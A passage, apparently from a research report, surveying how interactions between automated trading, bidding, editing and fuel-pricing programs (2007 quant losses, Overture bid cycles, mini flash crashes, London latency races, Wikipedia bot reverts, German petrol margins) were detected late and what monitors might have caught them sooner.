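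Hyperliquid, an exchange that keeps its accounts on a public blockchain, left a much better record. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) combined the exchange's public trade data with account snapshots from Allium, a company that indexes blockchains, and used the trades to update each snapshot to the moment of interest. It found $2.047 billion of auto-deleveraging between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, after the cascade began at 20:50. The reconstruction is incomplete because some accounts had no usable snapshot or did not match the trades. Still, outsiders made it without a subpoena within five months, as long as two federal agencies took to produce the joint report on the Flash Crash using their legal powers.

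Traders knew within minutes that liquidations were triggering more liquidations, because exchanges publish their liquidation rules. Measuring the effect took months. One candidate for an early warning signal is critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In prices, it would appear as a rising correlation between one movement and the next. The signal appeared before five of seven crypto cascades since 2022. It missed the cascades of February 2025 and October 2025, the second of which was the largest of the seven. Both began with sudden news about tariffs, but that cannot fully explain the misses, because the April 2025 cascade also followed a tariff announcement and did show the signal.

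A direct measure of how closely liquidations followed one another might do better, but nobody can test it on the earlier cascades with the same data. The trade log begins on 25 May 2025, so it covers only the October cascade out of the seven.

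## Studies of old trading, bidding and editing logs

Exchanges, search engines and online encyclopedias keep detailed records for routine purposes such as settling trades, billing advertisers or undoing vandalism. Researchers who studied these records, sometimes many years later, found programs responding to one another in ways that few people had been watching for. Gaps in the records limited what the researchers could prove, just as the 2010 inquiry missed Sarao because its data lacked cancelled orders.

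### The hedge-fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable American hedge funds lost a great deal of money. They were quantitative or "quant" funds, which use models to buy hundreds of shares that look cheap and bet against hundreds that look expensive. (To bet against a share, a fund borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less.) The two sides are equal in value, so a rise or fall in the whole market should make little difference. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, but the funds still lost heavily. Within a week, the press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

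The funds would not reveal what they held. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple fund of the same type on public share prices. Every day, the imaginary fund gives stock *i* the weight

ωᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / *N*

where Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day and Rₘ is the average return of all *N* stocks. A negative weight is a bet against the stock. The fund therefore buys yesterday's losers and bets against yesterday's winners, and the weights add up to zero. Suppose there are only two stocks, and yesterday one rose 3% while the other fell 1%. The average is 1%, so the fund bets against the first and puts the same amount into the second. If the first falls 1% today and the second does not move, the fund earns 1% of the amount on each side.

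Khandani and Lo applied the rule to 3,724 American stocks. The rule ignores trading costs, and real funds used more elaborate models, but many of them also made money when prices overshot and came back. When somebody sells a large portfolio in a hurry, the shares that fell yesterday keep falling today, and a fund that follows the rule keeps buying them. The last column of the table assumes that the fund has borrowed enough to hold positions worth eight times its capital, which multiplies the basic return by four.

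| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Simulated fund | With borrowing (8:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Between Monday's close and Thursday's, the fund that used borrowed money lost a quarter of its capital. Friday's rebound is the best evidence that hurried selling caused the loss, because such selling distorts prices only for a while. If investors had changed their minds about what the shares were worth, prices would have stayed at their new levels. Losses were also heaviest in some groups of mid-sized companies, where large quant funds prefer to trade because the smallest companies' shares are hard to sell in bulk and the largest offer little profit.

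Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Funds with similar models held similar shares, so they lost money too. Many then sold some of the same shares to reduce their positions, either by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". The first sale would have hurt the other funds even if none of them had reacted, but the later sales were a reaction to losses that other funds' selling had caused. The later sales were therefore an interaction harm, although people rather than programs made many of the decisions to sell.

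The danger had been building for years. The same simulated fund came through August 1998 almost unharmed, even though the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse that month. As more money, much of it borrowed, competed for the same small profits, this competition cut the rule's average daily return from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund that held positions of twice its capital in 1998 needed positions of nearly nine times its capital to earn the same return in 2007.

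The operators noticed first because they were losing money. Some also knew the cause, according to Khandani and Lo, who remark that it is odd to explain something insiders already understood. In a follow-up that used transaction records, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) found that the selling had begun earlier than they first thought, with a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. The simulated fund had made a small profit on both days, so the selling did not show up in closing prices. Their first draft is dated 20 September 2007, which makes the detection lag for outsiders 50 days counting from 1 August, and longer counting from the gradual selling in July that the follow-up also found.

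If the simulation had been used as an alarm with a fairly natural threshold, a daily loss of twice the 2006 standard deviation (1.04%), it would have gone off at the close on 7 August and on each of the next two days, and on no other day between 30 July and 31 August. Five weeks are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but the first alarm would have come before the two worst days. However, a fund manager who learned that everybody was selling would have wanted to sell too, and that kind of selling caused the damage. The alarm would have been more useful to the banks that lent to many of these funds and could have eased their limits for a few days.

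### Overture's climbing and collapsing bids

Khandani and Lo had only indirect evidence from public prices. A log of every bid is much better because it can reveal the rules the programs followed. Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, sold the advertising links that appear with search results. Advertisers bid for a search phrase, the highest bidder got the top place, and each advertiser paid its own bid for each click. Overture also offered a program that bid automatically. The advertiser set a maximum bid, and the program raised the bid by a cent whenever that would win a better place and lowered it whenever a smaller bid would keep the same place.

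Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, explain what happens when two such programs bid against each other. Suppose the minimum bid is $0.05, and the first advertiser will pay up to $0.60 for a click and the second up to $0.80. The first bids $0.05 and the second $0.06. The first program then raises its bid to $0.07, the second to $0.08, and so on until the second reaches $0.60. Since the first advertiser won't pay more than that, its program drops its bid to $0.05, which is still enough for second place. The second program is now paying $0.60 for a top place it could keep for $0.06, so it lowers its bid to $0.06 and the two programs start outbidding each other again.

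As with the two booksellers, each rule is sensible as long as the other bid doesn't change. But the advertisers had told their programs when to stop, so the bids collapsed instead of rising into the millions. The top bid in this example averages about $0.33. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the next-highest bid, so the second advertiser could bid $0.80 and pay $0.60. It would gain nothing from a program that lowered its bid, because the price would stay the same.

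Yahoo gave Edelman and Ostrovsky every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003. They found that bids for most phrases followed a sawtooth pattern most of the time. To estimate what these cycles cost, they took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click to that advertiser. They then calculated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the loss its presence causes the others and so gives everyone a reason to bid honestly.

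On popular phrases (those with ten or more bidders on average), the alternative auction would have raised 7% to 9% more than Overture's actual rules, depending on how the phrases are weighted. Across all phrases, it would have raised about a third less. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular phrases more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable phrases was growing. They also note that their estimates are minimums, since an advertiser's highest bid may be less than the click was worth. But the comparison is between two complete sets of rules, so it does not isolate the effect of the cycles. The evidence that Overture lost money is therefore limited to its busiest markets. Advertisers certainly got a worse allocation, because the one that valued the top place most held it only about half the time.

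Google and Yahoo both moved to rules based on the second-price auction, which removed the reason for the sudden drops, but some of the jostling for position continued. Between 23 March and 4 April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten phrases on each search engine about every seven minutes. The median time before a different advertisement took the top place was 14 minutes on both. For "mesothelioma", a cancer caused by asbestos, two websites on Yahoo kept replacing each other all afternoon. Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data for that period, so they could not tell whether prices were also cycling. When several places are for sale under a second-price rule, honest bidding is not always the best policy, because an advertiser may prefer a lower place at a much lower price.

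The cycles were already widespread when the data begin, so they started no later than June 2002. An early draft, Edelman and Ostrovsky's *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, is dated 29 September 2005, so disclosure came at least three years and three months after the cycles started. Overture's staff may well have noticed them earlier, since they held the log and had supplied one of the bidding programs, but no date for that is public. An alarm for top bids that repeatedly fall by more than half and then climb back by pennies would have gone off in most of Overture's markets. Few of those alarms would have been false, but nobody could have dealt with them one search phrase at a time, and the solution was to change the rules for everyone.

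### Price jumps too fast to see

Stock-market logs are larger than Overture's, but the versions that researchers can buy usually omit the traders' identities, which has kept one argument going for more than a decade. While studying the aftermath of the 2010 Flash Crash, Nanex noticed that the prices of individual shares often jumped and sometimes recovered within a second or so. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), co-written by Nanex's Eric Hunsader, reports 18,520 such jumps between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. Some jumps took only 25 milliseconds.

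Johnson and colleagues argued that programs cause these jumps by crowding into the same strategies. The sizes of jumps that lasted more than a second fitted a power law, the usual pattern for price movements over longer periods. The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, so they took this as the point below which only machines are trading.

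Their model explains why that might matter. Each program looks at the last *m* price movements, up or down, and uses whichever of its strategies has been working best. The market contains 2^(*m*+1) substantially different strategies. With *m* = 3 there are 16, so if 100 programs are trading, an average of about six share each strategy, and they buy or sell together without coordinating. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of programs. When strategies outnumber programs, swings grow only with the square root of the number of programs, because most trades cancel out. Very fast programs have to be simple, so their *m* is small and many of them share each strategy.

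The jumps may not have come from programs reacting to one another. Even a jump too fast for people to respond to could begin with one large order, which a person could have placed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined 5,140 jumps from four turbulent months and traced 68% to intermarket sweep orders. US rules normally prevent an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. A sweep order is exempt if its sender also sends orders to take the best prices elsewhere. It can then use up the whole queue on one exchange, even though other exchanges have better offers waiting behind their best ones. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs's share price fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades involved were marked as sweep orders.

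Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested whether 5,529 crashes and spikes in large American companies' share prices during 2007 and 2008 came from programs reacting to one another or from single large orders. If programs were reacting to one another, the best available price should have moved in many small steps. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, it moved by at least 0.5% in a single step, which suggests one large order. The time stamps were accurate only to a second, so the researchers had to guess how trades were spaced within each second.

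Studies with more precise timestamps still do not support the crowding theory. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found 526 jumps in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 jumps happened on 28 January alone, during a wave of forced buying by investors who had bet against certain shares. The biggest price steps tended to involve little trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened before a jump. Both findings suggest that a modest order had arrived when few other orders were waiting. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) could distinguish fast traders from others on Nasdaq, and judged that the fast ones tended to behave well during these crashes.

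Most of the jumps were therefore probably not caused by harmful interactions between programs. A large order that runs through a thin queue would move the price even if no other program reacted. In up to 40% of Braun and colleagues' sample, however, programs may have been reacting to one another. Even where a large order moved the price, the queue may have been thin because programs were cancelling their orders in response to other cancellations. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that deciding between explanations might require traders' identities, and thirteen years later Henrichs and colleagues were still asking for complete order books.

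The earliest jumps in Johnson and colleagues' data date from 2006. According to Golub and colleagues, the public first heard of such jumps in late 2010, from Nanex, an outsider with no stake in the trades. The symptom therefore took at least four years to become public, but there is no detection lag to report because researchers still disagree about the cause. Few have measured the harm. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the jumps had almost reversed after one trade, so anyone who sold at the bottom got a bad price. In about 30% of cases, the price had recovered by less than a fifth even after dozens of trades, so some of these may have been ordinary price changes that happened quickly.

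The widening gap between buying and selling prices may not be a reliable warning, because Henrichs and colleagues averaged it only over periods around jumps and so did not measure how often it widens harmlessly. Any warning would also have to go to another program, since no person could act on it in time.

### Speed races and failed orders

Another fast interaction remained hidden because the usual data recorded only successful messages. Suppose the price of a share rises on one exchange. For a fraction of a second, an offer to sell at the old price remains on another exchange. Several programs rush to accept it, while the program that posted it tries to cancel it. That exchange handles messages one at a time, so one program succeeds and the others fail. An ordinary order-book record shows only the resulting trade or cancellation, because failed messages do not change the book.

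Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, avoided this problem by using the messages themselves. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, which has the legal power to demand such data. The London Stock Exchange handed over every message about the 350 largest British companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015, including its replies to programs whose orders had come too late. The researchers identified races by looking for clusters of successes and failures at the same price within a tiny interval.

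Shares in the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's, and small random delays inside the exchange's computers had reversed the order. The races made up about 22% of all trading in those shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

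Each race was worth about £2, and together they were worth roughly £1,100 a day for each company's shares. One in five winners was losing money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that races cost 0.42 basis points of everything traded, or 42 pence on every £10,000. Firms that post prices recover these losses by slightly widening the gap between their buying and selling prices for everyone. An exchange could eliminate the races by, for example, collecting orders for a moment and then filling them all together, which would make trading about 17% cheaper by this measure. If other countries' share markets resemble London's, the races are worth about $5 billion a year in total.

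These figures depend on the definition of a race. When Aquilina and colleagues allowed up to three milliseconds between the first and last message, the share of trading in races doubled to 44%. The loss is also small compared with the fall in trading costs since computers replaced people on trading floors. But it is an interaction harm by the definition used here, because a firm whose price is briefly out of date loses nothing until another program reacts to it. Firms outside the top six bear most of the loss, since they posted 58% of the prices that racers took and did only 20% of the taking.

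The racers knew about the races from the beginning, since they received the failure messages and had spent fortunes on faster connections. Outsiders could not establish the scale. The writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged" in a 2014 book, while a lobbyist for fast traders dismissed widespread racing as a "myth" in 2016. The London exchange's computers already held the data that could have settled the matter, but the first version of the study appeared in 2020, more than four years after the recorded races. Nobody has dated the first race, so the detection lag was at least that long.

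These races would have been unusually easy to detect with a monitor that counted failed orders arriving within microseconds of a successful one. At one race a minute, the pattern would have been obvious within a day. False alarms would have done little harm, because no single race calls for intervention and only the total matters. Finding someone to act on the alerts would have been harder, because exchanges sell fast data feeds and space next to their own computers, which gave them a commercial reason not to look.

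### Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia publishes who made each edit, when, and what it changed, which is nearly all of the information the stock-market researchers lacked. Many of the editors are bots, programs that volunteers run to correct spelling, remove vandalism or maintain links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) searched all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 for reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

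Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German. Human editors on the English edition reverted one another only three times on average, but bots make far more edits, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Human editors often responded to a revert within minutes or a day, whereas the typical gap between two bots' reverts was a month, because bots work through the encyclopedia systematically and take a long time to return to the same page. Bots were also more likely than human editors to revert each other in turn. Some of these exchanges went on for years, slowly enough that a person watching a page could easily miss them.

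Most of these conflicts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Estonia to the French one. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions' naming rules differed slightly and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They saw no sign that owners were getting better at spotting conflicts. They also believed that the problem had ended in 2013, when many editions began taking these links from a central database called Wikidata. If so, an interaction that began in Wikipedia's early years came to light in 2016, about three years after it had stopped.

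Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that there had been much of a problem. Their best example is a bot called Addbot, which undid 146,614 other bots' edits on the English edition in twenty days in March 2013. From the log alone, it looks like the worst bot fight in Wikipedia's history. In fact Addbot was deleting old language links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its owner had asked permission in February, and the committee that approves bots had discussed the job and agreed to it within two days. (Addbot's work falls outside the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted it as conflict.)

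Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis and sorted the reverts by the short notes that bots leave with their edits. On the English edition, 49% concerned language links and 45% concerned double redirects. A redirect is a page that forwards readers to an article. If editors rename the article, the old redirect leads to another redirect, and a bot repairs it. If they later change the name back, the next repair restores the old redirect's earlier version and counts as a revert, although both bots worked as intended. Geiger and Halfaker identified only 1.39% of the reverts as genuine fights between bots.

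If the same share applied to the earlier study, one or two of the 105 reverts per bot would have come from a fight. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and both researchers had long studied its bots and thought well of how volunteers governed them. But they published their data and code, and the Addbot case is hard to dispute. Tsvetkova and colleagues may still be right about some of the language links. Two bots that alternately add and remove the same link for years are wasting effort, even if each has permission to do its job, and that would be a real but very mild interaction harm.

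The log was complete and both teams read it correctly, but it showed only that one program had undone another's work, not whether anybody minded. In the stock market, losses in pounds or dollars are at least a rough guide to that. On Wikipedia, it depends on what the bots' owners and the other editors were trying to achieve, which they had recorded in approval requests and in the notes attached to edits.

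An alarm for every revert between bots would therefore have been false most of the time, because only 1.39% of those reverts, about one in 72, belonged to a fight. Addbot alone would have triggered it five times a minute for twenty days. A better alarm would ignore jobs that the committee had approved and flag pairs of bots that keep reverting each other on the same page. It could go to the owners of approved bots, whom Wikipedia requires to respond to complaints, or to any administrator, who can block a malfunctioning bot.

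## Statistical studies of prices set by software

Germany has published nearly every price change at its petrol stations since 2013, but no register showed whether a manager or a program had made the change. When pricing software spread in 2017, economists had to infer from the prices which stations were using it. Wikipedia's log, by contrast, names the account behind every edit, and bots have their own accounts.

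### A public record of fuel prices

German drivers complained about fuel prices between 2008 and 2011, and the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority, investigated. According to the economics ministry's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Arbeit der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, 2018), the authority found that five oil companies dominated the regional markets and that their prices followed recurring patterns, but that there was no illegal agreement. The companies didn't need one because they could watch each other's prices across the country and respond quickly.

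Parliament responded by making prices even easier to watch. It set up a register within the Bundeskartellamt. Stations must report every price change to the register in real time, and it passes the prices on to apps for drivers. The government had opposed real-time reporting, partly because it doubted that more transparency would increase competition. In its own draft, the government had proposed weekly reports that included sales volumes and wholesale prices, but parliament left out the volumes and wholesale prices. The register's staff must tell the competition authorities about any sign of a cartel.

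Both drivers and fuel-pricing programs could use the feed. These programs need the current prices at nearby stations, which the register now supplied within minutes and free of charge. The register also gave researchers the data to study what the programs did.

### How economists inferred which stations used software

Four economists, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), published the first estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A revision with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) explains their method most fully and covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They reasoned that a station would suddenly behave differently when it handed its pricing to a program, so they looked for structural breaks in three markers: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how many minutes it took to respond to its nearest rival.

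For each station and marker, they asked whether behaviour shifted in a given week τ by fitting

*y* = α + β *D*(τ) + γ *X* + ε

where *y* is the marker's weekly value, *D*(τ) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on, and *X* is the price of crude oil. The coefficient β measures the size of the shift, and an F-statistic measures how unlikely such a shift would be by chance. They repeated this for every week except those near the ends of the period, where too little data lies on one side. The week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for the break.

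Picking the highest of about 109 results makes a false discovery much more likely, so the threshold must be higher. At the 5% level, the threshold for the F-statistic is 8.68 in this test, compared with about 3.9 for a test of one week chosen in advance.

A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager or a new rival, so Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter only if two of the three markers broke within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations. More than half of their breaks fell in the spring and summer of 2017. In December 2017, a trade magazine reported that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been available in Germany since the summer. Stations with a break in the number of daily price changes averaged 6.2 changes a day before it and 9.1 after. Response times fell from 63 minutes to 54.

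### Why they used head-office decisions

Comparing the margins of stations that adopted pricing software with those of other stations would be misleading, because the two groups differed from the start. Adopters were in denser areas and had more competitors. An owner might also buy the software because a new rival was reducing the station's profits, and the software would then appear to have caused the drop.

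Assad and colleagues needed an instrument, meaning something that made a station more likely to adopt the software but had no other effect on its margin. They used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted it, as a sign of whether head office was supporting the software. Brands often pay part of the cost of new technology. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in 1997, station owners paid up to $17,000 for each new pump and got $1,000 back. Head office presumably does not base such support on one station's local problems.

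Suppose support from head office raises adoption from 10% to 50% of a brand's stations, and the brand's average margin rises by 0.4 cents a litre. If the support affects margins only through the software, the extra 40% of stations must account for the whole rise, so the software added 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 cent a litre at each of them. In the German data, a station was 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the software when adoption among its brand's other stations was 10 points higher.

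A lot depends on this step. Without the instrument, adoption had a negligible effect on margins.

### What happened to margins

The average margin over the wholesale price was 8.3 cents a litre. Using the instrument, the 2021 version estimates that margins rose by 0.8 cents, or 9%, after adoption. They rose by 0.9 cents at stations with a competitor in their postcode, with no measurable increase at stations without one.

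The most important result comes from about 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations, where margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, when both stations adopted the software but did not change when only one did. This matches the definition of an interaction harm almost exactly, since the damage was measurable only when two programs competed with each other. The increase comes to €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Drivers would not have noticed it, because prices at a typical station vary by more than 3.2 cents per litre within a day.

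The numbers changed between versions of the study. The second row below comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), a September revision of the July draft. The last row comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarised the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* had accepted.

| Version | Test for adoption | Margin at adopting stations | Margin where every station adopted |
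|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Two of three markers within eight weeks | +12% | +30% (two stations) |
| September 2020 | Two of three markers within eight weeks | +9% | +28% (two stations) |
| January 2021 | Two of three markers within four weeks | +9% | +38% (two stations) |
| Accepted 2023, published 2024 | Two of four markers within four weeks | about +15% | almost +40% (two or three stations) |

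Some of the changes have clear reasons. The July draft measured margins over the price of crude oil, which mixes the refineries' profits with the stations', so later versions used regional wholesale prices. The January version also switched to a more popular grade of petrol. The accepted version stopped using the size of price changes as a marker and added two others, how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil and to the local weather. The pattern stayed the same throughout, and the published abstract (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) still reports that margins in two- and three-station markets rose only if all the stations adopted the software.

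The exact percentage is less certain. In the January version, the standard error on the 3.2 cents is 1.2 cents, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10% to 66%. Only about a hundred postcodes had two adopters by the end of 2018.

### Why the increase took a year

Margins rose gradually after the second station adopted pricing software. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, which could be chance, and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, which is borderline statistically significant. After a year they were 3.9 cents higher. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were learning to avoid competition. Programs that were bad at competing would have charged too much from the beginning and improved later. Learning programs in simulated markets also take a long time to settle on high prices.

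Changes in the stations' behaviour fit this account. Where both stations in a market had adopted the software, the chance that one would respond to the other's price cut by cutting its own price within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Stations did not respond to price increases more often. In an ordinary two-station market, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about three days a month, but this practically stopped where both had adopted the software.

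Fast matching keeps prices up by making price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, earning €8 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and sells 150 litres an hour, earning €10.50 an hour until the other matches it. Both then sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 7 cents, earning €7 an hour, until prices go back up three hours after the cut. If the rival takes an hour to respond, the station that cut its price gains €2.50 and then loses €2, for a net gain of 50 cents. If the rival takes five minutes, it gains 21 cents and then loses €2.92, for a net loss of €2.71. A program that tries this a few hundred times can learn to leave prices alone, even if it has no information about cartels.

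The delay has other possible explanations. The data end in December 2018, so only pairs that had both adopted the software by December 2017 could show an effect after more than a year, and those early pairs may have differed from later ones. Owners may have supervised the software closely at first and relaxed as they came to trust it. Nobody outside the software companies knows whether the German programs could learn in this way. The one published description of a2i's program does not mention experimenting with prices, which a program would have to do to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

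### Whether the software was the cause

Assad and colleagues include a legal disclaimer that, to their knowledge, there is "no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior" by any software company or fuel brand they mention. They saw no contracts or code. Harrington (2024) writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany", but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there, despite the advertisements. Kalibrate, a British competitor, had contracts with two brands that operate in Germany, Orlen and HEM. Something evidently changed at many stations in 2017, but no public source identifies the program responsible.

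Assad and colleagues ruled out several other causes. Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee in 2015, but leaving out markets with Shell stations made no difference. If stations looked like adopters only because they were reacting to a neighbour's software, adopters would nearly always come in pairs, yet 390 of the two-station postcodes had just one. Better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs could raise margins without weakening competition, but then stations with no rival nearby would also have gained, and they did not.

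That last argument is weaker than it looks. The estimate for stations without a rival is 0.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5, so the true figure could be from −0.7 to 1.3 cents, and the 0.9 cents that stations with rivals gained is well within that range. The comparison between postcodes with one adopter and those with two is better evidence.

The instrument is also open to doubt. German oil companies often set the pump prices at their stations, and the law on the register provides for this. If a head office introduced a more aggressive pricing policy in 2017, its stations' pricing would change abruptly and their margins would rise, with or without new software. As a check, Assad and colleagues replaced each station's brand with another brand from the same market and found no effect. This makes a nationwide cause unlikely but does not rule out a change of policy within one brand. But such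 a change would have to raise margins only where the other station's brand had made a similar change, which is less plausible.

Some stations may also have been counted as adopters by chance. If the dates of a station's breaks were unrelated, two of them would still fall within four weeks of each other about 8% of the time, and at least two out of three about 23% of the time. Breaks in response times could be dated at 5,227 stations. If all the other stations with a break had two datable markers, chance alone would produce roughly 1,800 adopters, more than half of the 3,323 counted.

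Assad and colleagues got similar results with stricter definitions, including one that required breaks in both petrol and diesel prices. They call their estimates lower bounds because the test must miss some adopters. Misclassifying stations would lower the estimate from a plain comparison, but it raises an estimate based on an instrument. In the earlier example, suppose the test misses a fifth of the real adopters and wrongly includes a tenth of the other stations. Recorded adoption then rises from 17% to 45% instead of from 10% to 50%, and the software appears to add 1.4 cents (0.4 / 0.28) instead of 1.

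On balance, the best available explanation for the higher margins in the paired markets is that the pricing programs were responding to each other. The 38% estimate may well be too high, and the case for learned collusion depends on a delay seen in a small number of postcodes.

### What a standing check could have shown

If the July 2020 draft counts as the diagnosis, detection took about three years from the software's arrival in mid-2017, and about two from when margins clearly rose. Disclosure came at the same time as the diagnosis. The closest thing to a first notice is the economics ministry's review, published in August 2018. The ministry observed that daily price cycles were becoming more pronounced and assumed that the fuel companies were using the register's data. It saw some signs that the register was helping competition but thought it was too early for a final judgement, and it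 recommended that the work continue as before.

The Bundeskartellamt could have run the same break test much earlier. The test cannot detect breaks in the last 15% of the period because it requires data from after a break. Running it at the end of 2017 on two years of prices would have covered breaks up to about 11 September, including the whole spring and summer wave.

An alarm based on one marker would have been useless, because almost every station could have set it off. Of the 13,022 stations that Assad and colleagues could test for the number of price changes, 12,919 had a significant break. Requiring two markers cuts the list to a size that staff could work with, but by the estimate above, perhaps half of the stations on it would not be real adopters. The error rate is higher for pairs of adopters, because both flags have to be right. If half of the flags are wrong at random, only a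 quarter of the flagged pairs consist of two real adopters.

The timing of the breaks is a better signal than the list of stations. Spring and summer 2017 made up about a quarter of the weeks the test covered but contained over half of the adopters' breaks, which is too large a share to be chance. The authority could then have written to the brands to ask which software they used, and a false alarm would have meant only some unnecessary letters. With the answers, it could have listed the adopters instead of guessing and watched margins in the paired markets. The increase would have become visible in the second half of 2018, more than a year before the study but after most of the rise had happened.

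This result depends less on hindsight than it might seem, because Assad and colleagues chose their markers from what software companies advertised, and the authority could have read the same advertising in 2017. But the researchers later replaced one marker with two others, so it was not obvious which ones to use.

Two other obstacles were more serious. First, the register held no wholesale prices, so its staff could not calculate margins from its data. Assad and colleagues got wholesale prices from a private price service. Second, the staff had a duty to report signs of a cartel, but two programs that match each other's price cuts may not count as a cartel. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a station breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, since authorities look for communication between competitors.

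### Online shops

Online marketplaces do not record which sellers use pricing software either, but the software can leave a simpler trace there. Before the German study, Chen, Mislove and Wilson looked for automated sellers on Amazon by checking whose prices followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. Assad and colleagues acknowledge that their response-time marker rests on a similar idea. The Amazon method would have picked out profnath, the bookseller whose price was always 0.9983 times its rival's. It works best for programs that follow simple rules like this and would easily miss one that also considers stock, demand and the time of day.

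Matching a rival's price does not require learning or collusion. Brown and MacKay, who studied online pharmacies, built a model in which sellers choose pricing programs instead of prices. The key factor in the model is that some sellers can respond faster than others. Assad and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions in Germany.

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the other's. If both set their prices at the same time, each does best at €4 and earns €32. Then one shop installs a program that always sets the best response to the other's price, which is 3 + *q*/4. The shop without the program knows that if it raises its price, the program will follow part of the way. Its best price is now €4.29, and the program charges €4.07. The shop without the program earns €32.14 and the one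 with it earns €33.15, so both gain and customers pay more at either shop.

This harm also comes from interaction, because the slower shop would have no reason to charge more than €4 if the faster shop's price did not respond. It would be very hard to recognise, since the faster shop's program is following a textbook rule for competing, its owner has the lower price, and neither shop is punishing the other. An authority that looked for matched price cuts would find nothing wrong.

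The fuel data do not fit this model. It predicts the largest effect where one seller changes prices quickly and the other slowly, but German stations with one rival did not raise their margins when only that rival adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues accept that the model may suit other markets, such as the one for cold medicines. The two markets therefore call for monitoring different warning signs, neither of which proves that prices are too high. For fuel, the sign is that both sellers have started to change prices quickly. For the pharmacies, it is a lasting gap in speed, which anyone who records prices every hour can measure.

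### What the authorities do with the data

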